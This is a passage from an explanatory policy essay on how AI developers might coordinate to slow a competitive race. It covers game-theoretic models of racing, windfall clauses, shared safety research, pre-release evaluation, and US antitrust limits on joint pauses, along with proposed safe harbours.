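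For some inputs the calibration fails, meaning that no strength of contest makes a 50 per cent research share the best choice for every developer:

- *The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.* This is awkward, because the median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. If the contest is as strong as in the main case, developers spend the full 95 per cent on research when the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months.
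- *The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent.* Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. Below the limit, impatience and the uncounted danger push developers past 50 per cent without any help from the prize.
- *Delay teaches too little.* The limit is a 12-month pause that still leaves a risk above about 49 per cent. If delay taught developers nothing, it would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.
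- *More than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having capable models rather than from training stronger ones.*

The model also leaves out revenue from customers. A real company would probably devote much less than 95 per cent of its computing power to research, because otherwise it would have almost nothing to sell. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, because the common rule remains much slower and safer than the race when Gan lowers the assumed danger or doubles the length of the takeoff period.

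### A common limit on speed

A rule shared by all developers addresses both of Gan's causes, because no developer can get ahead by hurrying and the limit accounts for the danger from all of them. If the rule is a law that applies above a certain capability level, it covers a newcomer as soon as the newcomer reaches that level, at least within the country that passed the law.

The main objection to a common limit is that developers would be tempted to cheat when everyone else complies. Developers that keep to the same limit finish together, so one that secretly speeds up is more likely to win the prize. A limit that politicians would accept might also impose too short a delay to achieve much. In Gan's main case, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent if a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months.

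### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause, which is a promise to give away much of any enormous profits, makes winning worth less. Gan doesn't model such a clause but does test a smaller prize for winning. When the prize equals a developer's other value instead of being three times as large, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

How large a pledge companies would accept depends partly on how they feel about the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues measure this on the same scale as enmity between rivals, where 0 means a donation is as good as winning and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5, a leader one month ahead chose a safety level of only 0.2. If the companies rate donations at 0.4, a pledge of 87 per cent of the prize is enough for the leader to take full precautions. Its expected payoff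 rises from 0.2 to 0.65, because it values a small part of a safe prize more than a whole prize that will probably end in disaster.

A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway would only lose money by signing a clause, so companies have more reason to sign when the race is close. Bova and colleagues also find that companies often have a stronger reason to accept a clause once they know their positions in the race, so most wouldn't want to abandon one they had signed before then. The eventual winner might want to weaken it, though.

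Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so a newcomer that took the lead and refused to sign would release the others from their promises. The main objection to the clause is that a company with enormous profits from AI might be powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money. The clause also does little about prizes that a company can't give away, such as the prestige of being first.

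### Sharing safety research and incident reports

Sharing safety research lowers the risk at any given speed, but it doesn't make speed less profitable. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept to the same speed. They would instead race faster, which would raise the risk to 66 per cent but leave most of the benefit intact.

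Sharing safety methods and accident reports is the remedy that depends least on who is ahead. A newcomer can use published safety methods without joining anything, and its rivals can learn from its accidents if it reports them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that they tested only models that were already public.

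Companies may have too little reason to share safety information. Mengesha argues that they invest too little in preparing together for emergencies because each bears the costs of its own work while the benefits spread across the industry. Reporting an accident can also lead to lawsuits or reveal a weakness to rivals. Mengesha proposes shared procedures and permanent meeting places for developers, drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness.

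### Outside access to unreleased models

Letting outside evaluators examine models before release helps most when developers have already agreed on a limit, because hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Without an agreement, outside evaluation leaves both of the causes Gan identifies in place, so a developer could pass every inspection and still race.

Evaluators also have access only at companies that grant it, so a new leader could refuse them unless a law required access. The companies' main objection is that evaluators would see trade secrets. That is a reason to use independent evaluators instead of a rival's staff, who might work out release dates or product plans from an unreleased model.

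### What American competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as automatically illegal, whatever the motive.

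Felstead thinks that most joint safety work, including testing each other's models and exchanging incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Companies couldn't legally agree on a minimum price for safer models, even to pay for safety research, and exchanging planned release dates would be risky. A pause is the hardest case because it restricts output. The table gives Felstead's view of four pause designs that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

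| Design of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any model fails a safety test | High; a court might find it automatically illegal |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Lower than with a contract, but still significant |
| A law requires the pause | None |

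Without a new law, the legally safest design is therefore a unilateral pause, which achieves the least in Gan's model. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) adds that commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. A court might rule differently if the danger were a catastrophe that would harm outsiders, but a company that relied on this would be taking a large risk, since private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

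The threat of lawsuits is real. Nine days after Dario Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than the executives' public support for pacing, because courts don't treat similar behaviour by rivals as an agreement in itself. Still, Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason the companies don't collaborate more.

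### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour sets conditions under which companies can cooperate without breaking the law or, in weaker versions, without expecting the government to sue. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on their pace. The proposals differ on whether they would cover such limits.

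The broadest proposed antitrust exemption is in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would cover both sharing information about serious AI risks and agreeing to delay training or release. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The government could also seek an order against an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk.

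The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

The government could also publish new guidelines. The old ones, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew in December 2024, generally protected collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of a market. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, wants to restore that limit and raise it to 25 per cent for research. Such limits would help small companies but probably not the leading AI developers, whose combined share would be too large. The think tank CEI instead asks for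 a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has invited developers to bring him their concerns. Woodward also pointed to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing information about cybersecurity threats. That statement is a good model for incident reports, but as Mondaq notes, it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates.

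### Would coordination protect the incumbents?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among some lawmakers and smaller technology companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has its own interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups, wants safe harbours to depend on market power and industry concentration (*Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment*, 2026).

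One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites a long history of companies using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed government guidance.

The charge that coordination protects the leaders from competition is stronger against some forms of coordination than others. If the leaders slow down and smaller companies don't have to, the smaller companies get time to catch up. But if the leaders write a standard for every developer, expensive audits would burden start-ups most, and the standard might favour the methods that the leaders already use.

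In Gan's model, there is no safety reason to keep newcomers out once a common rule binds every developer. The number of developers doesn't affect the common speed, and it doesn't affect the risk unless each new developer adds its own danger. Without a common rule, fewer rivals mean a slower race, so a company could defend almost any barrier to entry as a safety measure.

The Senate bill only partly deals with this problem. Its explicit ban on boycotts and dividing markets applies to the exchange of information. For joint delays, the main protection against abuse is the requirement that companies act almost entirely for safety. The bill also keeps the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret and sets no maximum length for a delay. A start-up might therefore not know that its larger rivals had agreed on a limit, and might be unable to challenge the terms before they took effect.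 Public notices with an expiry date would make it easier to learn of such agreements and challenge them, and the companies could still leave out the technical details of a dangerous capability.
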